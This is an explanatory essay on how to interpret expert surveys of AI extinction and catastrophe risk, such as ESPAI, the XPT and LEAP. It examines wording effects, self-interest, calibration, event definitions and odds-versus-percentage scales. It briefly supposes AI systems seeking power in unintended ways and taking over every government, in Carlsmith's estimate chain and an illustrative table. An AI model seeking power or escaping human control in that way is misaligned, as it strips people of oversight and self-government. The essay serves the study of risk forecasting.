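# Checking expert surveys of AI catastrophe risk for wording effects, self-interest and poor calibration

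## What the surveys ask and how an answer can mislead

For about a decade researchers have asked AI specialists how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something about as bad. The answer people quote most often is 5%, from the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,778 researchers took part in October 2023 and that the median respondent gave the worst outcome offered a 5% chance. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 results had not yet appeared when she wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods in October 2025.

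The 5% figure is the median probability that respondents gave to the worst of five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) on humanity. The question told them to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among the five effects, which ranged from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

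A reader may infer a fair amount from this figure about opinion among AI researchers in late 2023. It is a median, not the share of researchers who expect extinction, and it does not measure agreement, since answers of 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6% have the same median as answers of 0, 1, 5, 30 and 80%. It is also three years old. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard University, still used 5% as its benchmark for expert opinion, taking it from a more direct extinction question in the same survey that also had a median of 5%. The study lists progress in AI since 2023 as one reason why its audience might differ from the researchers.

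To conclude that the risk is near 5% because the typical respondent said 5%, a reader has to assume that respondents had the same event in mind as the reader, that another fair wording would have produced much the same number, that respondents reported what they believed, and that events they give a 5% chance tend to happen about 5% of the time.

Some commentators reject such estimates altogether. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) criticizes a post in which the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Shendruk argues that such a percentage sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim that has no data behind it. (Shendruk gives the date as 2030, but ten years from September 2026 end in 2036.) Grace and colleagues are more cautious about their numbers than the people Shendruk criticizes.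 They warn that their respondents are experts in AI research who may lack skill at forecasting, and they treat the answers as only part of the evidence. Which view is right depends on what a probability for a one-off event can mean.

### Probability as a degree of belief

The probability of rolling a four with a fair die can be read as a frequency, since about 1,000 of every 6,000 rolls come up four. Nobody can rerun the arrival of advanced AI, so the 5% has to be a degree of belief. One way to measure such a belief is to offer a choice between two tickets for the same prize, one that pays if the event happens and one that pays if a ball drawn blindly from a bag of 100 is red. A person who finds the tickets equally attractive when the bag holds five red balls has a 5% degree of belief that the event will happen. Two people with different information can settle on different numbers without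 either having made a mistake.

Shendruk is therefore right that the figure is not based on a record of past AI catastrophes, but that alone does not make it meaningless. A surgeon estimating the risk of an operation nobody has tried also has no record of past cases, so a patient would want to know how accurate the surgeon's earlier estimates were.

Forecasters are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that events they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to each of 50 events and 70% to each of another 40. The forecaster is calibrated if 5 of the 50 and 28 of the 40 happen. If 15 of the 50 happen instead, the forecaster's "10%" has meant about 30% in practice, and it would be reasonable to read the next "10%" that way.

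A forecaster can be well calibrated and still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a resident who says "30%" every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Calibration is also hard to establish for low probabilities, which many answers about extinction are. If a forecaster gives 5% to each of 20 unrelated events, and 5% is the right probability, there is a 36% chance that none of them happens (0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times). If the right probability is 10%, the chance is still 12%, so a record of no events does little to tell a calibrated forecaster from one who is off by a factor of two. For forecasts of 1%, about 300 unrelated events would have to fail to happen before the record would suggest, at the usual one-in-twenty threshold, that 1% was too high.

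### Why nobody can score an extinction estimate directly

Testing calibration takes hundreds of events, and extinction supplies only one. Suppose that one respondent says 5%, another says 0.1%, and the century passes safely. A safe century had a 95% chance on the higher estimate and a 99.9% chance on the lower one, so it favours the lower estimate by a factor of 0.999/0.95, or about 1.05. A reader who initially found the two respondents equally credible would now favour the lower estimate by roughly 51 to 49. Extinction would favour the higher estimate by fifty to one, but nobody would be alive to use that evidence.

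Some questions run to the year 2100, and the ESPAI question behind the 5% has no end date, so any score would arrive long after the decisions the estimates were meant to inform. Respondents know this, so they have little to lose by giving a careless or convenient answer. An ordinary bet on the outcome would not give them a reason to answer carefully and honestly, because anyone who correctly bet on extinction would not be alive to collect.

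Researchers have to assess the answers indirectly, by looking at how they change with the wording, how they vary with what respondents stand to gain, and how accurate the same people were on questions that have since resolved. Much of this evidence comes from ESPAI and from two projects of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge forecasts.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were superforecasters, who had a documented record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and experts in fields related to existential risk. They forecast long-run risks and dozens of near-term developments, and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, outcomes were known for 38 of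 the questions.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025, surveys 339 experts from industry, academia and policy each month, along with superforecasters and members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The ninth survey, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, covered catastrophe, which *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines as the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start. That definition allows for survivors, who could score the forecasts.

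### Three faults in an answer

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording or the answer scale when the thing asked about stays the same. In ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked in two ways when respondents expected AI to reach a milestone. Half of the respondents received a set of future years and gave the probability that AI would reach the milestone by each. The other half received a set of probabilities (10%, 50%, 90%) and gave the years. Both halves were describing the same curve of rising probability over time, so any systematic gap between their answers comes from the form of the question. The gap does not show which form is more accurate. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote that they did not know, and they averaged the two with equal weight. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review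 of the field, lists framing effects among the limits of expert surveys, along with selection bias and anchoring. Anchoring is the pull of a number that a person has just seen, and it is itself a framing effect when the number comes from the question's examples or its answer scale.

A motivated answer is one shaped by what the respondent gains from giving it or believing it, whether or not the respondent knows this. Such an answer can be insincere or sincere. A researcher at an AI company who privately thinks the risk is 20% but writes 2%, for fear that a higher figure would invite regulation, is being insincere. A colleague might also write 2% and mean it, and would rather hold a ticket that pays out with a 3% chance than one that pays out if catastrophe happens. But the colleague has spent years among people who dismiss the worry, on a salary that depends on the work continuing, and this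 has made arguments for danger seem weaker than they otherwise would.

Self-interest can bias honest answers even when no money is at stake. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants in a tournament like the XPT may look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely as the risk of embarrassing feedback on their accuracy falls.

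Self-interest can also push estimates up. A safety researcher whose grants depend on AI being seen as dangerous can exaggerate the danger, or come to believe in it too readily. For company staff the direction is uncertain, since a high figure may frighten regulators but may also make the product sound powerful. Shendruk calls the extinction probability the AI industry's favourite statistic. Anyone who tests for self-interest should therefore write down the expected direction before looking at the answers, because otherwise almost any pattern will seem to confirm the suspicion.

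Even a sincere respondent who isn't swayed by wording or self-interest can be poorly calibrated, so that things they call 5% likely happen 1% or 20% of the time. Knowing how to build a system gives little practice in estimating how often unusual things happen. Calibration can sometimes be tested without rare events. When LEAP panelists forecast a quantity, such as the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist, they also give a 25th percentile, the value they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below. Across 40 such questions, a calibrated panelist should see about ten outcomes fall below that value. Every question that resolves adds evidence about calibration, whereas a question about a rare disaster adds almost none when the disaster doesn't occur.

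### What each fault leaves in the data

Researchers can't tell from a single answer whether wording, self-interest or poor calibration has distorted it. An answer of 5% could come from someone who has just read a list of large percentages, someone who is hiding their real view, someone who has talked themselves into a comfortable view, or someone who is honest but badly calibrated. The differences between them appear only when the wording, the reward, the respondent's position or the question changes.

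| Fault | Trace in the data | Check that can find it | What else could leave the same trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | Groups formed at random give different answers to different wordings | Split-ballot experiment: researchers give respondents different versions of a question at random | The versions name different events |
| Insincere report | Answers shift when honesty pays | Payment that rewards honest answers | Payment makes people think harder |
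| Sincere belief bent by interest | Answers vary with respondents' stakes, even when honesty pays | Comparison of people with different stakes; comparison of one person's near and distant forecasts | People chose their jobs because of what they already believed |
| Poor calibration | Events given 5% happen much more or less often than one time in twenty | Seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or soon will and the expert does not | Luck, if few questions have resolved |

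Paying for accurate forecasts can distinguish the two researchers at the AI company. The usual method is a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting the probability they believe. If the payment is large enough to outweigh the fear of regulation, the insincere researcher's answer rises from 2% to 20%. The colleague still answers 2%, because the colleague believes it. If payment doesn't change the answers to a survey, there is no sign of insincerity, but the result doesn't show whether self-interest has biased what respondents believe. Proper scoring rules don't work for extinction, because there is no outcome on which to base payment, so researchers have turned to intersubjective scoring, which rewards people for how well they predict other people's answers.

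Beliefs distorted by self-interest are the hardest of these faults to identify. If company staff give lower risk estimates than academics, their interests may explain the gap, but so may their knowledge of the systems or the fact that people who fear AI seldom apply to build it. Karger and colleagues suggest a mechanism that would lead the same person to give extreme forecasts for distant dates but ordinary ones for the next few years, which events will soon test. This pattern is better evidence than a gap between professions because it compares each person with themselves, but it is not decisive. Someone who sincerely expects a long quiet period and then a sudden disaster would give the same forecasts.

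Forecasters' calibration can be checked only on questions that have resolved, and the question of AI catastrophe has not. A good record on next year's AI benchmarks is evidence about a person's judgement, but researchers have only begun to investigate how far that evidence applies to forecasts for 2100. The XPT's organisers wanted to find out whether short-term accuracy is linked to long-term forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The LEAP team plans to identify its most accurate panelists and see what they believe about other topics, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

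A survey's summary figure can also mislead when every respondent is honest and well calibrated. Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and the median would shift if worried or bored researchers were more likely to reply than others.

Because some versions of a question name different events, as the table notes, a reader should check whether the events are the same before comparing percentages from different surveys. ESPAI asked some respondents when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines will be able to do every occupation. If those are the same event, a gap between the dates is a framing effect. If respondents thought of an occupation as more than the sum of its tasks, the gap may reflect a real difference in what they expect. Grace and colleagues could not tell which reading was correct. A reader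 who skips this check will mistake disagreements about the event for faults in the respondents.

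## Establishing which event a reported probability refers to

About thirty AI specialists in the XPT gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a median 12% chance that it would cause a catastrophe by then. Nearly the same people answered both questions in the same months, so the fourfold gap comes from the size of the disaster each question described. The superforecasters gave 0.38% for extinction and 2.13% for catastrophe. Anyone quoting "the experts' estimate of AI risk" can pick whichever number suits them, so a reader comparing surveys first has to find out what each one asked.

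### What has to happen

According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the XPT's AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, the extinction question covered both outright extinction and any fall in the world's population below 5,000. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, explained in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the team asked separately about catastrophe, using the same threshold as LEAP, a tenth of humanity dead within five years, or some 800 million people today.

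ESPAI's direct questions cover "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which includes outcomes where everyone survives. The better-known HLMI question is even looser, because extinction is only an example of its worst category, "extremely bad". Each respondent had to decide whether that category also included a permanent world dictatorship or a war that killed a billion people.

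Three invented outcomes, all before 2100 and all caused by AI, show how far the definitions diverge.

| Outcome | XPT extinction | ESPAI extinction or disempowerment | LEAP catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineered virus kills 900 million people in three years and civilisation recovers | No | No | Yes |
| AI systems take over every government for good and nobody dies | No | Yes | No |
| A war leaves 3,000 survivors within a year | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes |

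Extinction as the XPT defined it falls almost entirely within both the ESPAI and LEAP events, so a person with coherent beliefs would give it the lowest probability of the three. The ESPAI and LEAP events overlap, but neither contains the other. Someone who fears a quiet takeover can reasonably give the ESPAI event a higher probability than the LEAP event, and someone who fears pandemics can reasonably do the reverse.

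Other surveys use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* (2026) presents a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer in rounds and see one another's answers in between. The 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years under business as usual. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that the highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or had "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". The death threshold is about one eight-hundredth of LEAP's, and financial losses alone could qualify.

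LEAP also included a question about a smaller "harm event", one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The same panel's median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 is between 1% and 5%, depending on how fast AI advances. A headline that reported 62% as the risk of catastrophe would therefore give a figure at least twelve times too high.

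A figure can also cover more causes than readers assume. In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the XPT's organisers reported that the median domain expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. Those figures cover all causes, including nuclear war and pandemics, and the experts included specialists in those fields. Reading the 6% as the risk of extinction from AI would double the AI specialists' own estimate.

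### Deadlines and assumptions

ESPAI's best-known extinction question has no end date, whereas the XPT's questions covered 2030, 2050 and 2100. Only forecasts for the same date can be compared directly, because forecasters don't spread the risk evenly over time. Scaling the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% for the 78 years to 2100 in proportion to time would give about 0.04% for the eight years to 2030, but they gave 0.0001%, roughly 400 times less. The AI specialists' 3% would shrink to about 0.3%, but they gave 0.02%. Both groups put most of the danger late in the period, presumably after much more capable systems arrive.

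An assumption written into the question can matter as much as the date. ESPAI's 5% is conditional on HLMI, so a respondent who gives that answer and thinks HLMI has an 80% chance of ever existing implies only a 4% chance of a disaster that follows from it. In a survey after the XPT, participants estimated extinction risk by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the domain experts' from 2% to 6%. Hadshar notes that the follow-up also replaced the 5,000-person definition with the word "extinction", so the assumption may not account for the whole rise.

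Some published estimates come from a chain of such assumptions. Hadshar sets the XPT's catastrophe forecasts beside an estimate of about 14% by 2070 from the researcher Joe Carlsmith, and explains its derivation in a note. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems of the relevant kind, 80% that there are strong incentives to deploy them, 40% that systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that do, and 65% that some systems then seek power with high impact. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, so the estimate is their product, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65, or about 0.135. Carlsmith's example of high impact is more than $1 trillion of damage, which is far less severe than the death of a tenth of humanity.

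### ESPAI's three extinction questions

AI Impacts wanted to know how much the wording mattered, so in 2023 it gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. Two of them had also appeared in 2022. All three asked for the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and Grace and colleagues report these answers:

| Cause and time limit in the question | Year | Respondents | Mean | Standard deviation | Median |
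|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 22.1% | 5% |
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 26.2% | 10% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 26% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2% | 5% |

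The means and medians look stable from year to year, but respondents gave a higher average probability to extinction through loss of control than to extinction through AI advances of any kind. The first can't be more likely than the second, because it is one of the ways the second could happen.

The gap could be due to chance. The standard error estimates how much a mean would typically vary between samples from the same pool, and it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of respondents. In 2023 it was 23/√1,321, or 0.63 points, for the broad question and 26/√661, or 1.01 points, for the loss-of-control question. The standard error of the difference is √(0.63² + 1.01²), or about 1.19 points, so the gap of 3.2 points is 2.7 standard errors. If the true averages were equal, a gap this large would occur less than one time in a hundred. The 2022 gap was in the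 same direction and larger, at 4.8 points, but the samples were so small that it is only about 1.8 standard errors.

No respondent saw more than one of the three questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the group averages are inconsistent. Because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, the researchers who were asked about loss of control would, apart from chance, have averaged about 16% on the broad question. So at least one of the averages differs from what these researchers would say if they compared the two questions. The distortion is probably larger than 3.2 points, because AI could also destroy humanity while under someone's control, for instance through deliberate misuse. Consistent answers would therefore have averaged clearly higher on the broad question.

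The reason for the difference is harder to identify. It may be a framing effect, in which naming a cause brings a specific scenario to mind, while "future AI advances" leaves respondents to think of one themselves. Or some respondents may have read human inability to control AI as a premise and estimated how likely extinction would be once control was lost. A higher number would then be reasonable, because it answers a different question. The published averages fit either explanation, and neither explanation shows whether 16% or 19% is nearer the truth.

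The medians exaggerate the difference between the two questions. Grace and colleagues found that 47% of respondents gave at least 10% on the broad question, where the median was 5%, and 51% did on the loss-of-control question, where the median was 10%. People tend to give round numbers, so many answers sit at 5% and many at 10%. The median then jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as the share giving 10% or more passes half.

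The 100-year limit barely changed the answers. The median stayed at 5%, and the mean fell by 1.8 points, about 1.7 standard errors, which could be chance. The share giving at least 10% fell from 47% to 41%, so some respondents probably noticed the limit. A small drop makes sense if respondents expect the danger to come with HLMI, since their combined forecast gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2047. But it would also appear if people had one rough number for "AI doom" and gave it regardless of the deadline. The XPT follow-up also found little change among experts when it moved the deadline from 2100 to 2200, still assuming AGI by 2070. Their median rose only from 6% to 7%, while the superforecasters' rose from 1% to 3%. A ten-year version of the ESPAI question would be a much better test, because respondents who attend to dates should give a far lower number.

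Another pair of averages in the survey is harder to reconcile. The mean probability of extinction or disempowerment was 16.2% on the broad question, but the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was only 9% on the HLMI question, which every respondent also received. The second figure should be higher, since the extremely bad category should include extinction and presumably disempowerment. For the averages to be consistent, more than seven percentage points of that risk would have to come from worlds in which HLMI never arrives or AI destroys humanity first. Few people who worry about AI describe the danger that way.

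Both medians were 5%, which Grace and colleagues take as a sign that respondents mostly had extinction or disempowerment in mind when they answered the HLMI question. The means fit that reading less well. The answer format may explain part of the gap between the means. Respondents whose probabilities for five outcomes must add up to 100% can raise the probability of the worst outcome only by lowering another, a constraint that a stand-alone question doesn't have.

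### LEAP's forecasts for slow and rapid progress

LEAP's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, avoids some of these problems by fixing both the death toll and the dates. It also asked for separate forecasts for a world in which AI progress up to 2030 is slow, with AI as a capable assistant to human workers, and a world in which it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's probabilities of an AI-caused catastrophe were:

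| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the rapid figure is more than twelve times the slow one. The median probability of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15% in the rapid world. The institute also calculated AI's share of each expert's total risk estimate, and the median share was about two-thirds in the rapid world and roughly 30% in the slow one.

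None of these percentages is an expert's overall probability of catastrophe. To get that, one has to weight each conditional answer by how likely the person thinks that world is. Suppose a panelist gives 2% in a slow world and 10% in a rapid one, like the median expert, and 4% in a moderate world in between. Suppose also that the panelist thinks slow progress 40% likely, moderate 40% and rapid 20%. The overall probability by 2100 is then

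0.40 × 2% + 0.40 × 4% + 0.20 × 10% = 4.4%.

The rapid-progress scenario contributes 2 of those 4.4 points, although the panelist thinks it unlikely. If the weights were 20%, 30% and 50%, the total would be 6.6%. The method works only if the weights add up to 100%, so the three scenarios must cover every possible future.

This arithmetic is valid for one person's answers but not for medians, because the median answer to each question may come from a different person. The following example uses three invented panelists and, for simplicity, only two worlds.

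| Panelist | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if rapid | Risk if not | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1.9% |
| B | 30% | 2% | 2% | 2.0% |
| C | 60% | 30% | 5% | 20.0% |
| Median of the column | 30% | 10% | 2% | 2.0% |

Combining the three medians gives 0.30 × 10% + 0.70 × 2%, or 4.4%, but the median of the panelists' overall probabilities is 2.0%. With other panelists, the combined figure could be too low instead. Using averages instead of medians also fails if the people who expect rapid progress tend to think it more dangerous, as C does. The safe procedure is to calculate each person's overall probability before taking the median, which requires every panelist's individual answers to all the questions, including how likely they think each scenario is.

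### What LEAP asked about the pace of progress

LEAP's first wave appeared to supply those scenario weights. Murphy and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and reported average expert answers of 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. Their report and the accompanying announcement initially presented the 23% as the chance of rapid progress.

LEAP panelists forecast "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the general level of AI progress. The 23% is therefore a forecast of a vote share rather than the probability that the scenario will occur.

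A vote share equals a probability only if the panelist expects the whole panel to agree and to be right. One panelist might think rapid progress is 20% likely, and expect 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The expected vote share is then 0.20 × 80% + 0.80 × 10%, or 24%. Another might think rapid progress is only 10% likely but expect the panel to be easily impressed, with 90% choosing "rapid" if it happens and 17% if it doesn't. That also comes to about 24%, so the two give the same answer even though one thinks rapid progress is twice as likely as the other does.

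The best answer also depends on the scoring method. LEAP scored this question by squared error, so the best answer was the expected share, which was 24% in both cases. If it had used absolute error, the first panelist's best answer would have been 10%, the more likely of the two vote shares.

Critics raised these points publicly soon after the report came out in November 2025, and the team accepted much of the criticism. They agreed to make clear that panelists were choosing the best match among three scenarios, and by early December they had rewritten the result as the share of panelists expected to choose "rapid". They defended the design because people in 2030 may well disagree about which scenario came true, so a plain probability of rapid progress could never be scored, but the panel's verdict can be. The critics asked for both questions, which seems right, since one would record what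 panelists believe and the other would give researchers something to score.

Correcting the text doesn't establish what panelists meant. The scenario descriptions ran to several pages, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted answering with a personal probability of each scenario. Nobody knows how many others did the same, so the 23% is probably a mix of vote shares and probabilities.

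One critic thought the slow scenario was so ambitious that it came close to AGI, and objected that panelists had no option for anything slower. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" covers slower futures too, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. That scenario includes AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) notes that by May 2026 the evaluation organisation METR had measured an Anthropic model succeeding 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person about three hours. The slow scenario therefore no longer looks ambitious for 2030, at least on software.

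Errors in the weights given to slow and rapid progress have a fairly small effect on the estimated risk of catastrophe. Given the median expert's estimates of the risk in each scenario, moving ten percentage points of probability from slow progress to rapid adds 0.8 points to the risk by 2100. Doubling the risk assumed under rapid progress, from 10% to 20%, would add 2.3 points even if rapid progress had only a 23% chance.

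LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. AGI here meant a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals on nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The question then asked when this would happen if it did, and the median answer was 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute combined the two answers in a heading as a median forecast that AGI will occur by 2050. An expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40%, half of 80%.

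## Testing whether the answer changes with the wording and the answer scale

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked 912 college graduates the XPT's extinction questions, and their median answer was a 5% chance that humanity will die out by 2100. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" instead of giving a percentage, and the median fell 750,000-fold, to 1 in 15 million. The median for extinction caused by AI fell 600,000-fold, from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

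The event and the deadline were the same both times, so at least one of these medians is a poor guide to what the graduates believed. The AI researchers in ESPAI also gave their 5% as a percentage, so readers need some idea of how much that figure depends on the scale.

### Splitting respondents at random

The standard test is a split-ballot experiment. Researchers write two versions of a question, randomly assign each respondent to one, and compare the two groups' answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike, apart from chance, in optimism, knowledge of AI and anything else that could affect an answer, so a gap too large to be chance must come from the question. The versions should describe the same event and differ in only one respect, because otherwise nobody can tell which difference caused the gap. Each respondent should see only one version, since people who see both may try to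 make their answers agree.

Comparing two separate surveys is a poor way to test for effects of wording or answer scale. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median member of the Harvard audience chose the 40–60% band on a question adapted from ESPAI, where the median answer was 5%. But the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and it answered more than two years after ESPAI's respondents. The organisers had also replaced a free choice of number with bands and added a phrase about "unimpeded" AI. Any of these differences could have produced part of the gap.

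A split ballot can't detect a bias that all its versions share. All of ESPAI's extinction questions ask for a percentage, so their similar medians of 5% or 10% don't show how researchers would have answered if asked for odds.

### Percentages and odds

Two things changed between the graduates' two surveys, which were not a split ballot. The follow-up switched to odds and listed ten chances for comparison, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million). Odds make a tiny chance as easy to write as a large one, whereas a percentage below 1% needs decimals. Respondents may have learned from the examples what a small chance looks like, or they may have taken them as a hint that extinction belongs at the rare end of the list. The median chance they gave for AI extinction was a third of the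 listed chance of a newborn becoming president.

AI's share of the extinction risk in the graduates' answers changed much less. The median estimate for extinction from AI was 40% of the median for extinction from all causes in the first survey (2% out of 5%) and half of it in the second.

Psychologists found a milder version of this pattern decades earlier. In *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, Slovic and Monahan (1994) asked 191 adults, mostly students, to read 32 invented descriptions of people with mental illness and estimate the chance that each person would harm someone within three years. One group answered on a scale from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. The other group's scale had extra options at the bottom, from 5% down to less than 1 in 1,000, and a top option of "greater than 40%". The mean estimate was 44% on the first scale and 12% on the second.

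The participants also said whether they would call each person dangerous. The typical participant started saying yes at a probability of 60% on the coarse scale and 20% on the other, and both points are about 60% of the way along the options. People seem to have started with a rough sense of how risky the person was and then picked a matching position on the scale they were given. They ranked the 32 cases similarly on both scales, and the mean estimates had a correlation of 0.95 out of a possible 1. Participants called the person dangerous in 37% of cases on the coarse scale and 30.5% on the other, a much smaller difference than in the probabilities.

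AI Impacts doubts that researchers who write 5% in ESPAI mean something far smaller. Katja Grace argues that someone whose real guess was 0.0001%, and who felt obliged to give a whole number, would write 0 or 1. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which are hard to explain as mistaken attempts to give a minuscule number. She knows of no other study that has found a drop as large as the one among the graduates. She adds that researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers. If the figures were a mistake, more thought should have lowered them.

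Critics reply that the argument about whole numbers depends on people having a number in mind to begin with. They say many respondents start from a phrase such as "extremely unlikely but not impossible" and look for a figure that sounds like it. 5% sounds tiny among everyday percentages, which mostly run from 1 to 99, but the same probability written as 1 in 20 sounds enormous beside the chance of being killed by lightning. The students' behaviour on the two scales fits this explanation well. The point about reflection is also weak, because people who already fear AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it.

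Grace's strongest point is about the higher answers, and a rough calculation shows that they account for most of the mean. On ESPAI's broad extinction question, the mean was 16.2%, and 47% of respondents gave at least 10%. Suppose the other 53% really meant zero. Their answers were all below 10%, so they added at most 5.3 points to the mean. Without them the mean would still be at least 10.9%, but the median would drop from 5% to zero. The objection is therefore much more damaging to the median, which newspapers quote, than to the mean, unless the people who wrote 10% or 50% also chose their figures by how they sounded.

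### Whether experts are steadier

A member of the Forecasting Research Institute's staff, speaking personally, said that the size of the drop in the graduates' estimates had surprised the team. The staff member thought the XPT's participants were probably less affected, because most of the experts already had considered views on the risks and superforecasters should be more fluent with probabilities than educated members of the public.

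The critic who had raised the matter agreed that superforecasters and experts would be less affected than the public, but asked how much less. The graduates' answers fell by nearly six orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so the other groups' answers could fall by much less and still change greatly. If the superforecasters' answers fell by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four, both groups would be steadier than the public, yet the AI specialists' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 would drop from 3% to about 1 in 330,000.

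Research on psychiatrists gives the critic some support. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) gave questionnaires based on summaries of real patients to 409 members of a professional body for forensic psychiatry. The clinicians again gave lower estimates of the chance of violence when the scale had more small options, even when they had been taught how to make such judgements. So experience with a kind of risk doesn't remove the effect. But the clinicians had only just read about these patients, and an AI specialist who has argued about extinction for years may have a firmer figure in mind. The result therefore weakens the argument from fluency more than the argument from settled views.

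Odds don't always make a risk seem smaller. In *"1-in-X" bias*, Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon (2018) ran five experiments with 975 adults. They told some participants that the risk of catching malaria on a trip was, for example, 1 in 13, and others that it was 7 in 91, which is the same probability. Participants judged the "1 in X" risks higher in all five experiments, although the gap was statistically significant in only two. People with weaker numerical skills were no more prone to this bias than others, which is another reason not to count on numeracy as a protection.

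These experiments tested how people react to odds they are given, whereas the graduates had to produce odds themselves. The two results are compatible because if "1 in 100" feels more alarming than "1%", a person who wants to convey mild worry will choose longer odds, perhaps 1 in 1,000. The study of psychiatrists found both effects. Clinicians gave lower estimates on scales that asked how many patients out of a group would be violent than on probability scales, but at any given level of likelihood they rated a patient as a higher risk if the estimate came from the first kind of scale. *Communicating Violence Risk* adds that clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in hospital when told that "20 out of 100 patients" would be violent than when told that violence was "20% likely". A journalist who rewrites a survey's 5% as "one in twenty" therefore changes how readers perceive the risk,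 even though the number is the same.

### Years, tasks and occupations

ESPAI's timing questions come closer to a proper split ballot, since respondents were randomly assigned to estimate either probabilities for set years or years for set probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 2057 (34 years from 2023) among respondents given set years, and in 2040 (17 years) among those given set probabilities. Set years had also produced later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so the gap is unlikely to be a fluke.

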